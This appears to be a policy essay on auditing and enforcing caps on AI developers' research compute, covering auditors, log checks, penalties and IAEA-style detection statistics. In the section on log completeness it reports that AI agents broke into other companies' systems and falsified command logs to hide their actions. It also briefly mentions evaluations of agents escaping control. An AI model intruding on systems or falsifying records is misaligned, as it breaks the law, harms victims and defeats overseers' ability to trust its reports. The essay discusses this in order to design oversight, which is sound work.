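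*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists further measures. Wiping the servers' memory every few minutes would erase a new version of a model before the developer finished uploading it to the chips. Recomputing outputs would restrict hidden messages to less than 0.01 percent of the channel's capacity, making it hard to smuggle out rollouts. The essay estimates that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Finding new algorithms that get around the measures would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research. Installing the measures might also take about a year, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of a frontier developer's fleet.

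These restrictions would still permit research agents, because they run on inference. An agent could read experimental results, write code and plan the next experiment at a site that never updates a model's weights. It could also produce synthetic data and send it out as ordinary text. Recomputing the output would confirm that a permitted model had written it, but not that a research team planned to use it.

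The agent would have to run its training experiments elsewhere, and the cap would still limit them if they ran on monitored research chips. But the developer could move its agents' inference to the serving site and use its entire research allowance for experiments. An inference-only rule therefore helps enforce a ban on training, but a research cap also needs controls on who uses the site and where the results go.

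A waiting period for new models could limit how capable those agents are. elifland and romeo distinguish waiting periods that cover only a company's internal research from ones that also cover external use. If the rule covered only internal use, the developer could release its newest model to customers and have a contractor use it for research. Extending the wait to external use would prevent this but also delay the benefits to ordinary customers.

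Lui supports further work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it too heavily. The main alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers this more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue. A research cap also allows training, so the research chips would need this kind of verification even if all serving took place at inference-only sites.

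### How much leakage a cap can withstand

Supporters of a cap could accept some hidden research if the cap still slows the developer considerably. Without a cap, the developer would use 66 percent of its fleet for research. To reach that share under a 20 percent cap, it would have to relabel about 90 percent of its customer serving. If it relabelled a tenth, it would have little more than a third of the research compute it wanted.

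The formula for research speed given earlier suggests that a developer who cheated in this way would gain some speed, but most of the slowdown would remain. With a true research share of 25 percent instead of 20, progress would run at 65 percent of its uncapped speed instead of 58 if labour is unaffected, or at 38 percent instead of 30 if agents do all the labour.

Similarly, Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities research can miss some activities that improve a model, as long as restricting the rest still slows progress. The AI Futures Project also allowed for some leakage from published safety research when it forecast the effect of its minimum shares.

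This argument is weaker for very strict limits. Under the 70 and 25 percent minimums, relabelling a tenth of its serving would raise the developer's research speed from 31 to 46 percent of the uncapped speed if labour were unaffected, or from 8 to 18 percent if agents did all the labour. The developer would probably hide its most valuable work, so these figures may understate its gain.

A regulator could lower the cap to allow for expected leakage. If it wanted to keep actual research use near 20 percent of the fleet and expected 5 percentage points to leak, it would set the cap at about 15 percent. But a developer that obeyed the rule would have a quarter less research compute than one that cheated by the expected amount.

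## Who audits the declaration and what they need to see

A research cap needs someone outside the company to count racks, read meters and compare tokens with invoices. Dean and Larsen cover this in one sentence, the fourth and last step of their VCAD procedure, in which a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

According to the paper, a basic audit is unlikely to be enough because a company under a limit has strong reasons to cheat. The paper's diagram marks seven kinds of attack. Five are on the logging of jobs, and the other two, using outside compute and misclassifying research, are on the sorting of jobs into categories. Supplement B argues that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

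They summarize that supplement in one line, without giving a derivation or saying what the 6 percent is a share of. For the invented developer under a 15 percent cap, an error of 6 percent of all available compute is 20.2 million chip-hours a fortnight, enough to raise capabilities research from 15 to 21 percent of the fleet. If the error is 6 percent of the declared research, it is only 3.0 million chip-hours, and the true share is at most 15.9 percent. A regulator would need both the base and the derivation before relying on the figure.

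### What METR's access to Anthropic yielded

The closest precedent is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. It measured how much the company's research was speeding up, not how its compute was divided, but it relied on similar records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

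Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't search Anthropic's internal systems freely. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more than METR had expected. Such limited access may be enough for a cooperative study, but an auditor enforcing a cap would have to search the job logs directly, since a company that chooses which records to hand over can withhold the ones that matter.

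Even so, Anthropic's public risk report in August left out details that METR found in the private version. The public report, as Brinsa recounts, described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer could describe its compute in a similarly favourable way without stating anything false, and only someone with both versions would notice.

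Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

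Redactions had mattered much less a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let the evaluators study whether AI agents could escape control inside the company. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, they withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions probably mattered less because evidence about rogue agents is worth less to competitors than evidence about what makes a company's research faster. An audit of research compute would contain a lot of evidence about research speed.

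### Who could do the job

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Developer usually pays | Strong on records, weak on AI research | Can refuse to approve the figures | Routine, under professional duties |
| Specialist evaluator | May take no fee, but needs the developer's goodwill | Strong on AI research, few staff | None without a new law | By negotiation |
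| National agency | Independent of developers, exposed to politics | Has to recruit from the same small pool | Can demand records and impose fines, if a law allows it | Broad, if a law allows it |
| Rival company | Wants to find violations, and may exaggerate them | Very strong | None | Unacceptable to the developer |
| Foreign state | Wants to find violations, and may spy | Varies | Only what a treaty grants | Very narrow |

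Accounting firms already know how to check inventories, invoices and revenue, which is much of the work needed to verify a developer's total compute and how much of it serves customers. They would find it harder to judge whether a reinforcement-learning experiment counts as safety research. Some also do business with AI developers. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell ChatGPT to companies.

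Specialist evaluators can understand the experiments, but few such evaluators exist. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier says in Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026). Some supporters of a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and a risk evaluation about every four months doubt that there are enough auditors. Auditing fortnightly compute reports would mean 26 audits a year for each developer. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access must also consider whether the company will invite it back.

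A national agency can audit a developer without being invited. But Irwin reports that most people working on AI auditing in the US expect government to be too slow for the task, and critics often say the same of the Food and Drug Administration's handling of new medicines. An agency's power could also be abused for political ends. A compute cap leaves less room for this than the risk assessments the AI Futures Project also considers, but an agency could still classify a disfavoured company's borderline computing jobs more harshly than other companies'.

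Rival developers shouldn't see one another's records, but they could suggest ways to cheat that the auditor should test for, since they run similar clusters and know where the weak points are.

The best arrangement would probably combine three of these. An agency would appoint the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and demand any records a company refused to give them. An accounting firm would check chips, invoices and revenue, and specialist evaluators would check how the developer classified its research. For risk assessments, the AI Futures Project proposes giving several assessors employee-level access and averaging their estimates, with the same weights for every company. Similarly, two teams could separately classify the same sample of jobs, so that the regulator could see how much the capabilities share depends on who is judging.

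Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that has outside auditors check whether AI companies keep their own promises, which could include a promise to publish compute figures. The federal FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' risk practices are good enough, but Irwin considers it unlikely to pass in this Congress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors themselves need credible oversight, and proposes graded "assurance levels" to standardise what an audit can and can't establish. Grades would be useful for compute declarations, because one checked only against invoices deserves less trust than one checked against the computing jobs themselves.

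### Are the logs complete?

An audit should start by checking that the log is complete, since an auditor can't sample a job that isn't in it. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists the completeness of reported training activity among the open research questions, so no standard method exists yet.

The auditor can match the log to the chip inventory, hour by hour. It can also run test jobs without warning through the normal scheduler, a direct server login and a contractor's account. If any test job is missing from the log, real jobs run the same way could be missing too.

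The developer should send the auditor a copy of each log entry when the job finishes, so that later edits are visible. AI agents might tamper with records, as well as employees. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, some worked out how to make a command log show actions other than the ones they had taken. Research agents that launch thousands of experiments could corrupt a compute log without anyone at the company knowing, so the auditor should collect records from systems that the agents can't change.

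### From log entries to jobs and people

Next, the auditor picks entries and finds out what the jobs were for. For the ambiguous evaluation job in Dean and Larsen's sample log, the auditor would examine the code and the results, ask the job's owner who read the results, and look for the decision that followed.

The auditor should also trace results back to the jobs that produced them. It could pick a chart from an internal presentation, or an improvement that went into the latest model, and ask the developer which jobs produced it. Every experimental result used some compute, so a result without a logged job points to chips or hours that the developer left out. A developer can easily forge a log entry, but would find it much harder to keep a useful discovery out of every presentation, message and later model.

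Interviews can fill in what the records omit if the auditor chooses whom to interview and managers are not present. Staff can report events more reliably than quantities. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that auditors should not rely on staff to estimate a compute share. An auditor would learn more by asking staff whether anyone had told them to use a customer account, or which cluster ran last week's experiments. A survey could put these questions to many more people. METR, for example, asked 349 technical staff and managers how they used AI tools.

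### Employees who report violations

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections and human-led audits among the routes to verification. Employees may know about a disguised project that an auditor would never think to look for. They need legal protection from retaliation, a reporting channel that bypasses their managers, and a guarantee that confidentiality agreements don't apply to reports to the auditor.

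SB 53 provides part of this by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It also protects employees who report violations of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A compute law should name these engineers because they are the most likely to notice hours missing from the declaration.

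Whistleblowing may become less reliable as agents take over research. Hiding 17.1 million chip-hours a fortnight, a tenth of the compute used to serve customers under a 20 percent cap, means running about 51,000 chips around the clock. A project of that size used to require many researchers, any of whom might report it. If agents design and run the experiments, a handful of people could be enough. The agents' transcripts would then be the main evidence, so the developer should have to keep them.

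### Publishing what the auditor couldn't resolve

Dean and Larsen want the published report to include discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Without a rule on redaction, a developer could remove them. The regulator could let developers redact project names, methods and results, but require them to publish the total compute, the capabilities share, the estimated error and the number of unexplained chip-hours. A competitor couldn't learn how to train a better model from these figures, though it could learn when a large run began.

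A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts, approve them with stated exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. The same four options would be useful for compute declarations. If the auditor declined to give an opinion, the public would learn that it couldn't get enough evidence, even if the developer had redacted the specific reasons.

### What a false statement costs

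The consequences of a false declaration depend on where the company makes it.

| Channel | When a false figure is unlawful | Main consequences | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | If it deceives consumers or investors | Lost reputation, possible action under general fraud laws | No duty to publish in the first place |
| SB 53 framework | If it is a material falsehood about following the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Only California's attorney general can sue, and reasonable good-faith statements are exempt |
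| Securities filing | If it would matter to a reasonable investor | Investor lawsuits, regulators' penalties, possible prison for executives | The figure may not matter to investors |
| Dedicated law | If it is wrong by more than a set tolerance | Whatever the legislature chooses | Has to pass first |

At $2 per chip-hour, 17.1 million hidden chip-hours a fortnight are worth about $34 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 3 percent of that. Securities law is a stronger deterrent. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an executive who wilfully certifies a false periodic report faces up to 20 years in prison. The US securities regulator also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases.

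But securities law protects investors. If a developer declared 15 percent for research when the truth was 20, its revenue, costs and profit could all still be correct, and its lawyers would argue that no investor had lost anything. Private companies also don't file the regular reports that public companies do. A dedicated law could make it an offence to misreport the compute figure. If it copied the EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of worldwide revenue, a company with annual revenue of $32.4 billion, twice Anthropic's first-half revenue, would risk a fine of nearly $1 billion. The law could also deduct several times the hidden chip-hours from later research allowances, which would hurt even a developer that could easily afford the fine.

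In the economics of enforcement, a large enough penalty can make up for infrequent inspection. Gans and Holden find that for AI agents this works only if evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn in advance what an audit will examine. Otherwise, tougher auditing mainly leads those who still cheat to hide it better. The same reasoning applies to companies, though a company can't pay more than it has. Deleting logs or failing to keep them should therefore carry as heavy a penalty as the worst violation they could have revealed, so that a developer can't reduce its penalty by getting rid of the evidence.

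### When a state makes the declaration

Most of the checks described so far assume that different companies keep their own records and have different interests, but a government can coordinate what they report. A state that wants to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents can have them left out of the chip maker's shipment records, the cloud provider's rental records, the developer's logs and the utility's meter readings. The four sets of records will then agree, but together they prove no more than one of them would. The state can also direct its domestic auditors to approve the records, and it can treat an employee who talks to foreign inspectors as a spy.

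The state could also shift work between companies on paper. If one developer is near its cap and another is well below its own, the state can attribute the first company's jobs to the second. A foreign verifier could prevent this by capping the national total as well as each company's share. It should inspect several sites at the same time, so that the state can't move the same chips from one to the next.

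Evidence that the state can't rewrite is still useful, such as foreign suppliers' sales records, satellite images, and readings from meters and network monitors that the verifier has installed or tested. Sales records don't cover chips that the state makes itself. *AI Verification is needed* argues for making claims about AI development provable so that the US and China don't have to trust each other's assertions and documents. One such claim would be that certain chips run only inference.

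A foreign verifier also can't have employee-level access, because it might copy the model weights. Cankaya proposes a closed computing environment that analyses the inspected state's records and releases only a disclosure in a format that both sides have approved. Both sides rely on this environment to produce an accurate disclosure without revealing anything else. Repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring protect it, so neither side has to trust the other's digital hardware.

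No court can fine a state that cheats, and the other side's main response, leaving the agreement, is too drastic for a logging error. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a state can cheat with little fear if it can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate breach. The pre-agreed series of further disclosures that Cankaya recommends is therefore even more important between states than within one country.

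### Confidentiality, cost and antitrust

Anthropic's redactions show how much developers care about secrecy, but METR could still see the evidence that was withheld from the public. An auditor can see a great deal without publishing it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the METR researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, and they use codenames for them. For compute audits, a regulator could also require a separate team for each developer, bar auditors from moving to a competitor for a year or two, and let them read code only on the developer's premises.

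None of this removes the risk entirely, because an auditor that works for every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The auditor can limit the damage by holding little data. Most of an audit needs only chip types, times, account names and token counts, and the auditor has to open code or transcripts only for the jobs it samples.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of the organisation's main lines of work in 2026. If a permanent team of ten auditors for one developer cost the same, it would add about 0.03 percent to the $17.5 billion a year that the invented developer spends on its fleet at $2 per chip-hour. Reading agents' transcripts would cost more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits investigating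 the July break-in, which left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. Doing that every fortnight would cost about $10 million a year, still a tiny share of the developer's budget.

The harder problem in that investigation was that METR had to rely on OpenAI's models to read the material and wasn't sure how far to trust them. It also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limit, which eventually went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A developer that wanted to delay an audit could refuse such requests, so the law should guarantee the auditor enough compute, preferably on a different company's models.

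Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to voluntary schemes than to mandatory ones. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and courts can treat an exchange of current business information as evidence of such an agreement. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance on which exchanges they would normally accept, written for healthcare but used more widely. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and combined from at least five companies. Fortnightly reports that name each developer would meet almost none of those conditions. Publishing only an industry average wouldn't help much with so few leading developers, because each could subtract its own figure and learn a lot about the others.

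If a statute required the reports, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another, and the public version could appear three months late. Rivals deciding whether to keep to their own limits would want to know sooner, so the auditor could announce every two weeks which companies had stayed under the cap and publish the percentages later.

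## How large a gap to tolerate, and the chance of catching a violation

Some chip-hours will almost always remain unexplained after an auditor has checked the chips, the jobs, the electricity and the customers. In the first worked example, 12.5 million were unexplained, or 3.7 percent of the invented developer's total. To judge whether a gap of that size is worrying, a regulator needs to know how large a gap honest bookkeeping would leave. In this section, chip-hours are H100-equivalent hours available, and percentages of the fleet are shares of the 336 million available each fortnight.

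### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons, has faced the same problem for half a century. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between what a plant's books say it holds and what it measures:

**MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − ending stock**

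At plants that handle countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any difference. Plants that process powders and liquids can't measure them perfectly, so their MUF is rarely zero even when nothing is missing.

A compute declaration has elements of both. Chips have serial numbers, so a missing chip needs an explanation regardless of any statistical test. Chip-hours are more like powder, because timestamps, conversion ratios and the division of shared batches all add small errors.

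The IAEA publishes the standard error (a measure of the error's typical size) it expects in a plant's balance, based on operating experience from the 1970s. It is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for stored waste. No one has published a comparable figure for an AI developer, so the examples below assume 2 percent of the fleet's chip-hours, or 6.7 million a fortnight.

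### Setting an alarm level

Suppose an honest developer's remainder is normally distributed around zero and falls between -2 and 2 percent in about two thirds of fortnights. Sometimes it will be negative, meaning the developer appears to have used more chip-hours than it had.

The alarm level is the remainder above which the verifier investigates. The false-alarm rate is how often an honest developer exceeds it. The detection probability is how often a developer exceeds it after diverting a given amount of compute to undeclared research. For a one-sided test, which looks only for missing chip-hours, the formulas are:

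**alarm level = z × standard error**

**detection probability = Φ(diversion ÷ standard error − z)**

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard errors above its mean. The regulator chooses z to get the false-alarm rate it wants. For example, a z of 1.645 gives a rate of 5 percent, and a z of 2.326 gives 1 percent.

With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 percent of the fleet, or 11.1 million chip-hours. If the developer diverts 5 percent of its fleet, the detection probability is Φ(2.5 − 1.645), or about 80 percent. If it diverts 2 percent, the probability is Φ(1 − 1.645), or about 26 percent.

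| Share of fleet diverted | Chip-hours (millions) | Detection with 5% false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 13% | 3% |
| 2% | 6.7 | 26% | 9% |
| 3% | 10.1 | 44% | 20% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 80% | 57% |
| 10% | 33.6 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The remainder of 12.5 million chip-hours would trigger an alarm at a 5 percent false-alarm rate but not at a 1 percent rate, where the alarm level is 15.6 million. An honest developer would leave a remainder of at least 12.5 million in about 3 percent of fortnights. The IAEA generally sets a low false-alarm rate, such as 1 percent, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate.

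A one-sided test ignores negative remainders, which could mean that a developer declared more chip-hours than its chips supplied. A developer might do this by making up customer serving to meet a required minimum. The verifier could test for both kinds of discrepancy, but at the same overall false-alarm rate, its chance of detecting a 5 percent diversion would fall from 80 to 71 percent.

Poor records make diversion easier to hide. If the standard error were 4 percent and the verifier raised the alarm level to match, it would detect a 5 percent diversion only 35 percent of the time. Since the developer keeps the logs, it could benefit from keeping them badly. The regulator could instead fix the alarm level at 11.1 million chip-hours for any fleet of this size. An honest developer with a 4 percent error would then face false alarms in about one fortnight in five, giving it a good reason to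 improve its records.

### How often an alarm is real

With fortnightly checks and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an honest developer should expect 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 false alarms a year. If the errors are independent from one fortnight to the next, it has a 74 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At a 1 percent rate, it should expect one about every four years.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common cheating is. Suppose developers divert 5 percent of their fleets in one fortnight out of ten. In 1,000 fortnights, the 100 with diversions would produce about 80 alarms and the other 900 would produce about 45 false ones, so 64 percent of alarms would be real. If developers cheated in only one fortnight out of a hundred, only 14 percent of alarms would be real. An alarm justifies asking the developer questions, but it isn't enough evidence for a fine.

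### Small diversions over many periods

A developer that diverts 2 percent of its fleet will probably go unnoticed in any one fortnight, so the verifier should also keep a running total of the remainders. After 26 fortnights, the developer has diverted 52 percent of one fortnight's chip-hours. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of fortnights, to 2 × √26 = 10.2 percent. The diversion is then about five times the standard error, so the verifier is almost certain to notice it.

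Errors don't cancel out if they share a cause. If a wrong conversion ratio makes the available total 2 percent too low every fortnight, that error adds up as fast as the diversion, so a longer record doesn't make the diversion easier to detect. The IAEA calls these errors systematic and notes that repeating a measurement doesn't reduce them.

The table gives the chance that a check of the running total detects a steady 2 percent diversion, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In the mixed case, random errors of 1.6 percent and a shared bias of 1.2 percent combine to give the same 2 percent standard error in a single period.

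| Fortnights in the total | Independent errors | Mixed errors | Shared bias only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 64% | 40% | 26% |
| 10 | 94% | 46% | 26% |
| 26 | over 99.9% | 49% | 26% |

In the mixed case, even an endless record would give the verifier only a 51 percent chance of catching a violation. Reducing the bias would help more than collecting more data.

Inspectors at nuclear plants can estimate bias by measuring samples whose contents they already know. A compute verifier could estimate its own bias by running jobs of known size on known chips. It could also subtract the developer's average remainder over past periods, which would expose a new diversion. But if a diversion were already under way, the average would include it, and subtracting the average would hide it. The verifier should therefore set this baseline while inspectors are on site.

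A yearly total is poor at detecting sudden violations. If a developer diverts 10 percent of its fleet in a single fortnight, the fortnightly test would almost certainly raise an alarm, but the yearly total would do so only 25 percent of the time because it includes a year of random error. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares tests for nuclear plants that take stock frequently, explains that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. A regulator could run a fortnightly test and a running total together, setting a lower false-alarm rate for each.

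Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if AI were improving very fast, detection that takes several days might come too late, because an intelligence explosion could already be over. Even with independent errors, the running total takes ten fortnights to reach a 94 percent chance of detecting the 2 percent diversion. If AI were improving that fast, the verifier would need live readings from meters and networks, with the fortnightly accounts as a backup.

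### Comparing the error with the cap

An error that is a small share of the fleet's compute can be large compared with the research compute a cap allows. With a 2 percent standard error and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the verifier has a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion in one period if the developer diverts about 5.9 percent of its fleet. That is close to the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with stronger auditing, if their figure is a share of all compute.

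For the invented developer, 6 percent of the fleet is 60,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock.

| Limit on capabilities research | Chips the limit allows | 60,000 chips as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the fleet | 200,000 | 30% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 40% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 120% |

Under a 5 percent limit, a developer could more than double its research and still be within the margin of error in the accounting. This is a strong argument against setting a very strict cap before verification can support it.

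Suppose the regulator wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion equal to a tenth of what a 15 percent cap allows. That is 15,000 chips, or 1.5 percent of the fleet, so the standard error would have to be about 0.5 percent. The IAEA expects that precision when plants make plutonium fuel, but those plants use instruments and standards developed over decades.

### Sampling the declared projects

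The unexplained remainder doesn't reveal mislabelled research, because a mislabelled job still accounts for its chip-hours. To find it, the auditor has to examine individual projects. If it draws them at random in proportion to their compute, then:

**chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − mislabelled share)^number drawn**

Suppose Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 covers all 245.4 million chip-hours that the hypothetical developer, under a 20 percent cap, declares as something other than capabilities research or idle time.

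| Mislabelled share | Chip-hours (millions) | Detection with perfect review | Detection if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 12.3 | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 4.9 | 45% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 26% | 14% |

Even if the auditor reviews 30 projects perfectly and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 percent confident only that the mislabelled share is no more than 9.5 percent. A share of 9.5 percent would be 23 million chip-hours, more than a third of the 67.2 million the cap allows for research. If the auditor sampled only research outside capabilities, which uses 37.0 million chip-hours, the same result would rule out more than 3.5 million mislabelled chip-hours there but provide no evidence about customer serving. Sampling each category separately would therefore be better than taking one sample across all of them.

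The IAEA uses a similar formula to decide how many items to inspect:

**sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the chance of missing them all. The formula assumes that inspectors don't pick the same item twice. If the developer had 1,000 equally large projects and had mislabelled 20 of them, the auditor would need to examine 109 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the mislabelled ones. The IAEA calls a 90 percent chance a high level of verification. Its medium level, 50 percent, would require examining 35 projects, and its low level, 20 percent, would require 12.

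A new sample every fortnight gives the auditor more chances to catch a violation. If the developer kept mislabelling 2 percent, samples of 30 would catch it within five fortnights about 95 percent of the time. That assumes the auditor recognises every mislabelled item sampled. A cover story that fools the auditor in one review will probably work in later ones too.

Splitting a hidden project into a hundred small jobs doesn't lower the chance that the auditor draws one of them, because that chance depends on their total compute. But each small job might look more innocent when the auditor examines it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers that split or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and propose a way to detect this with data that cloud providers could realistically have. Linking small jobs by account and time would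 let the auditor review them as one project.

### Choosing the weakest check

A developer that wants to cheat will look for the method least likely to be caught. Suppose the verifier has a 99 percent chance of finding hidden chips and an 80 percent chance of noticing unexplained hours, but only a 30 percent chance of recognising research done through a contractor's account. The developer will use the contractor, so the verifier's chance of catching the violation is 30 percent. Raising the chance of finding hidden chips to 99.9 percent would not change that. Likewise, strong checks on the compute that auditors can see don't make up for weak checks on hidden compute, and Lifland's proposal requires both kinds of check.

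Several checks on the same kind of cheating reinforce one another. If three independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of exposing the contractor, the chance that at least one will is 66 percent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend combining tools this way because every tool has weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three using equipment on or near the chips and three relying on staff or intelligence agencies. The benefit disappears if all the checks rely on the same log, because one forged entry could defeat them all.

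The IAEA distinguishes two ways to conceal a diversion at a nuclear plant. An operator can keep accurate books and hope that the missing material looks like measurement error, or it can falsify the books, which inspectors can discover only by measuring items themselves. The operator can also exaggerate unverified entries such as waste. The IAEA's glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" because they let the operator adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value. Unverified idle time could serve the same purpose in a compute declaration.

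A developer can also divide a violation among these methods. Suppose it hides computing equal to 5 percent of its fleet, 1 percent by each of five methods: leaving hours unexplained, declaring hours idle, labeling work as customer serving, labeling work as safety research, and using a rival's chips. A separate check covers each method, with a standard error of 2 percent of the fleet, and the regulator sets the alarm levels so that an honest developer has a 5 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm.

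| How the verifier tests | All 5% hidden in one way | 1% hidden in each of five ways |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate tests | 59% | 16% |
| One test of the five discrepancies added together | 30% | 30% |

The regulator should use both separate tests, which are better at finding a violation concentrated in one figure, and the combined test, which is better at finding one divided among several. In nuclear accounting, *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* finds that the best test for a sequence of periods combines MUF with the differences between inspectors' and operators' measurements, weighted by their variances. For a developer, this weighting would keep a poor estimate of the compute used to serve customers from outweighing a precise count of idle chips. The auditor would need all five figures to calculate the combined test, which is a reason not to divide the work among auditors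 who never compare results.

### When cheating pays

The usual economic benchmark, which Gans and Holden take from the economist Gary Becker, is that a penalty deters a violation if its expected cost exceeds the gain:

**chance of an alarm × chance that an investigation confirms the violation × penalty > gain**

Suppose the invented developer diverts 2 percent of its fleet for two weeks. The 6.7 million chip-hours are worth $13.4 million at $2 each. If the chance of an alarm is 26 percent and the investigation always proves a real violation, the penalty would have to exceed $52 million to deter this. If investigators could prove only half of real violations, it would have to exceed $104 million.

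If investigations were perfect, deterring a 5 percent diversion would require a smaller penalty, about $42 million. The gain is two and a half times as large, but the verifier is much more likely to notice the diversion. Fines proportional to the hidden compute would therefore deter large violations better than small ones.

The price of the chips may also be a poor measure of what the developer gains. If research that puts the developer ahead of its rivals is worth ten times as much as the compute, each of these penalties has to be ten times as large.

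The AI Futures Project's idea of relying on whistleblowers and harsh penalties depends on this trade-off. If the chance that someone exposes the 2 percent diversion were only 5 percent, a penalty of about $270 million would offset the gain from the chips alone.

Harsh penalties also make investigators' mistakes more expensive for honest developers. If investigators wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, a $520 million penalty would cost an honest developer nearly $7 million a year on average. The developer would pay nothing in most years but, on rare occasions, would be fined the full $520 million for something it hadn't done.

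### From clarification to suspension

Since most alarms may be false, the response should start with a step that takes little effort and become more severe as the evidence grows. Baker and colleagues list steps from simple questions to shutting down chips. The table shows a possible schedule of these steps for the invented developer. The false-alarm figures assume a normal distribution, which may understate how often very large errors occur.

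| Trigger | Expected false alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder above 11.1 million chip-hours (3.3%) | 1.3 a year | Request for clarification |
| Above 15.6 million (4.7%) | One in four years | Focused investigation |
| Above 20.2 million (6%), or a false explanation | One in 28 years from the remainder alone | More intrusive access |
| Strong evidence of a continuing violation, or refusal of access | – | Suspension |

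The developer might find that the gap arose because it recorded a delivery too early or used an old conversion ratio. It should then have to correct the records and show evidence, such as a delivery note. Arms-control agreements have used permanent expert commissions to handle such questions, so that neither side has to make a public accusation over what may be a clerical error.

**Focused investigation.** The auditor could recount the chips at one site, or it could raise its sample from 30 projects to 149, a size that would give it a 95 percent chance of finding a mislabelled share of 2 percent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by having a plant's whole stock measured again, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives operators a reason to avoid discrepancies, and it could do the same for developers.

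With more intrusive access, the auditor could read code and transcripts that are normally closed to it. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would first have the developer's own staff compare the declaration with the work they know about. The auditor would inspect the code directly only if doubts remained. A regulator can treat a developer's refusal to give access as a violation.

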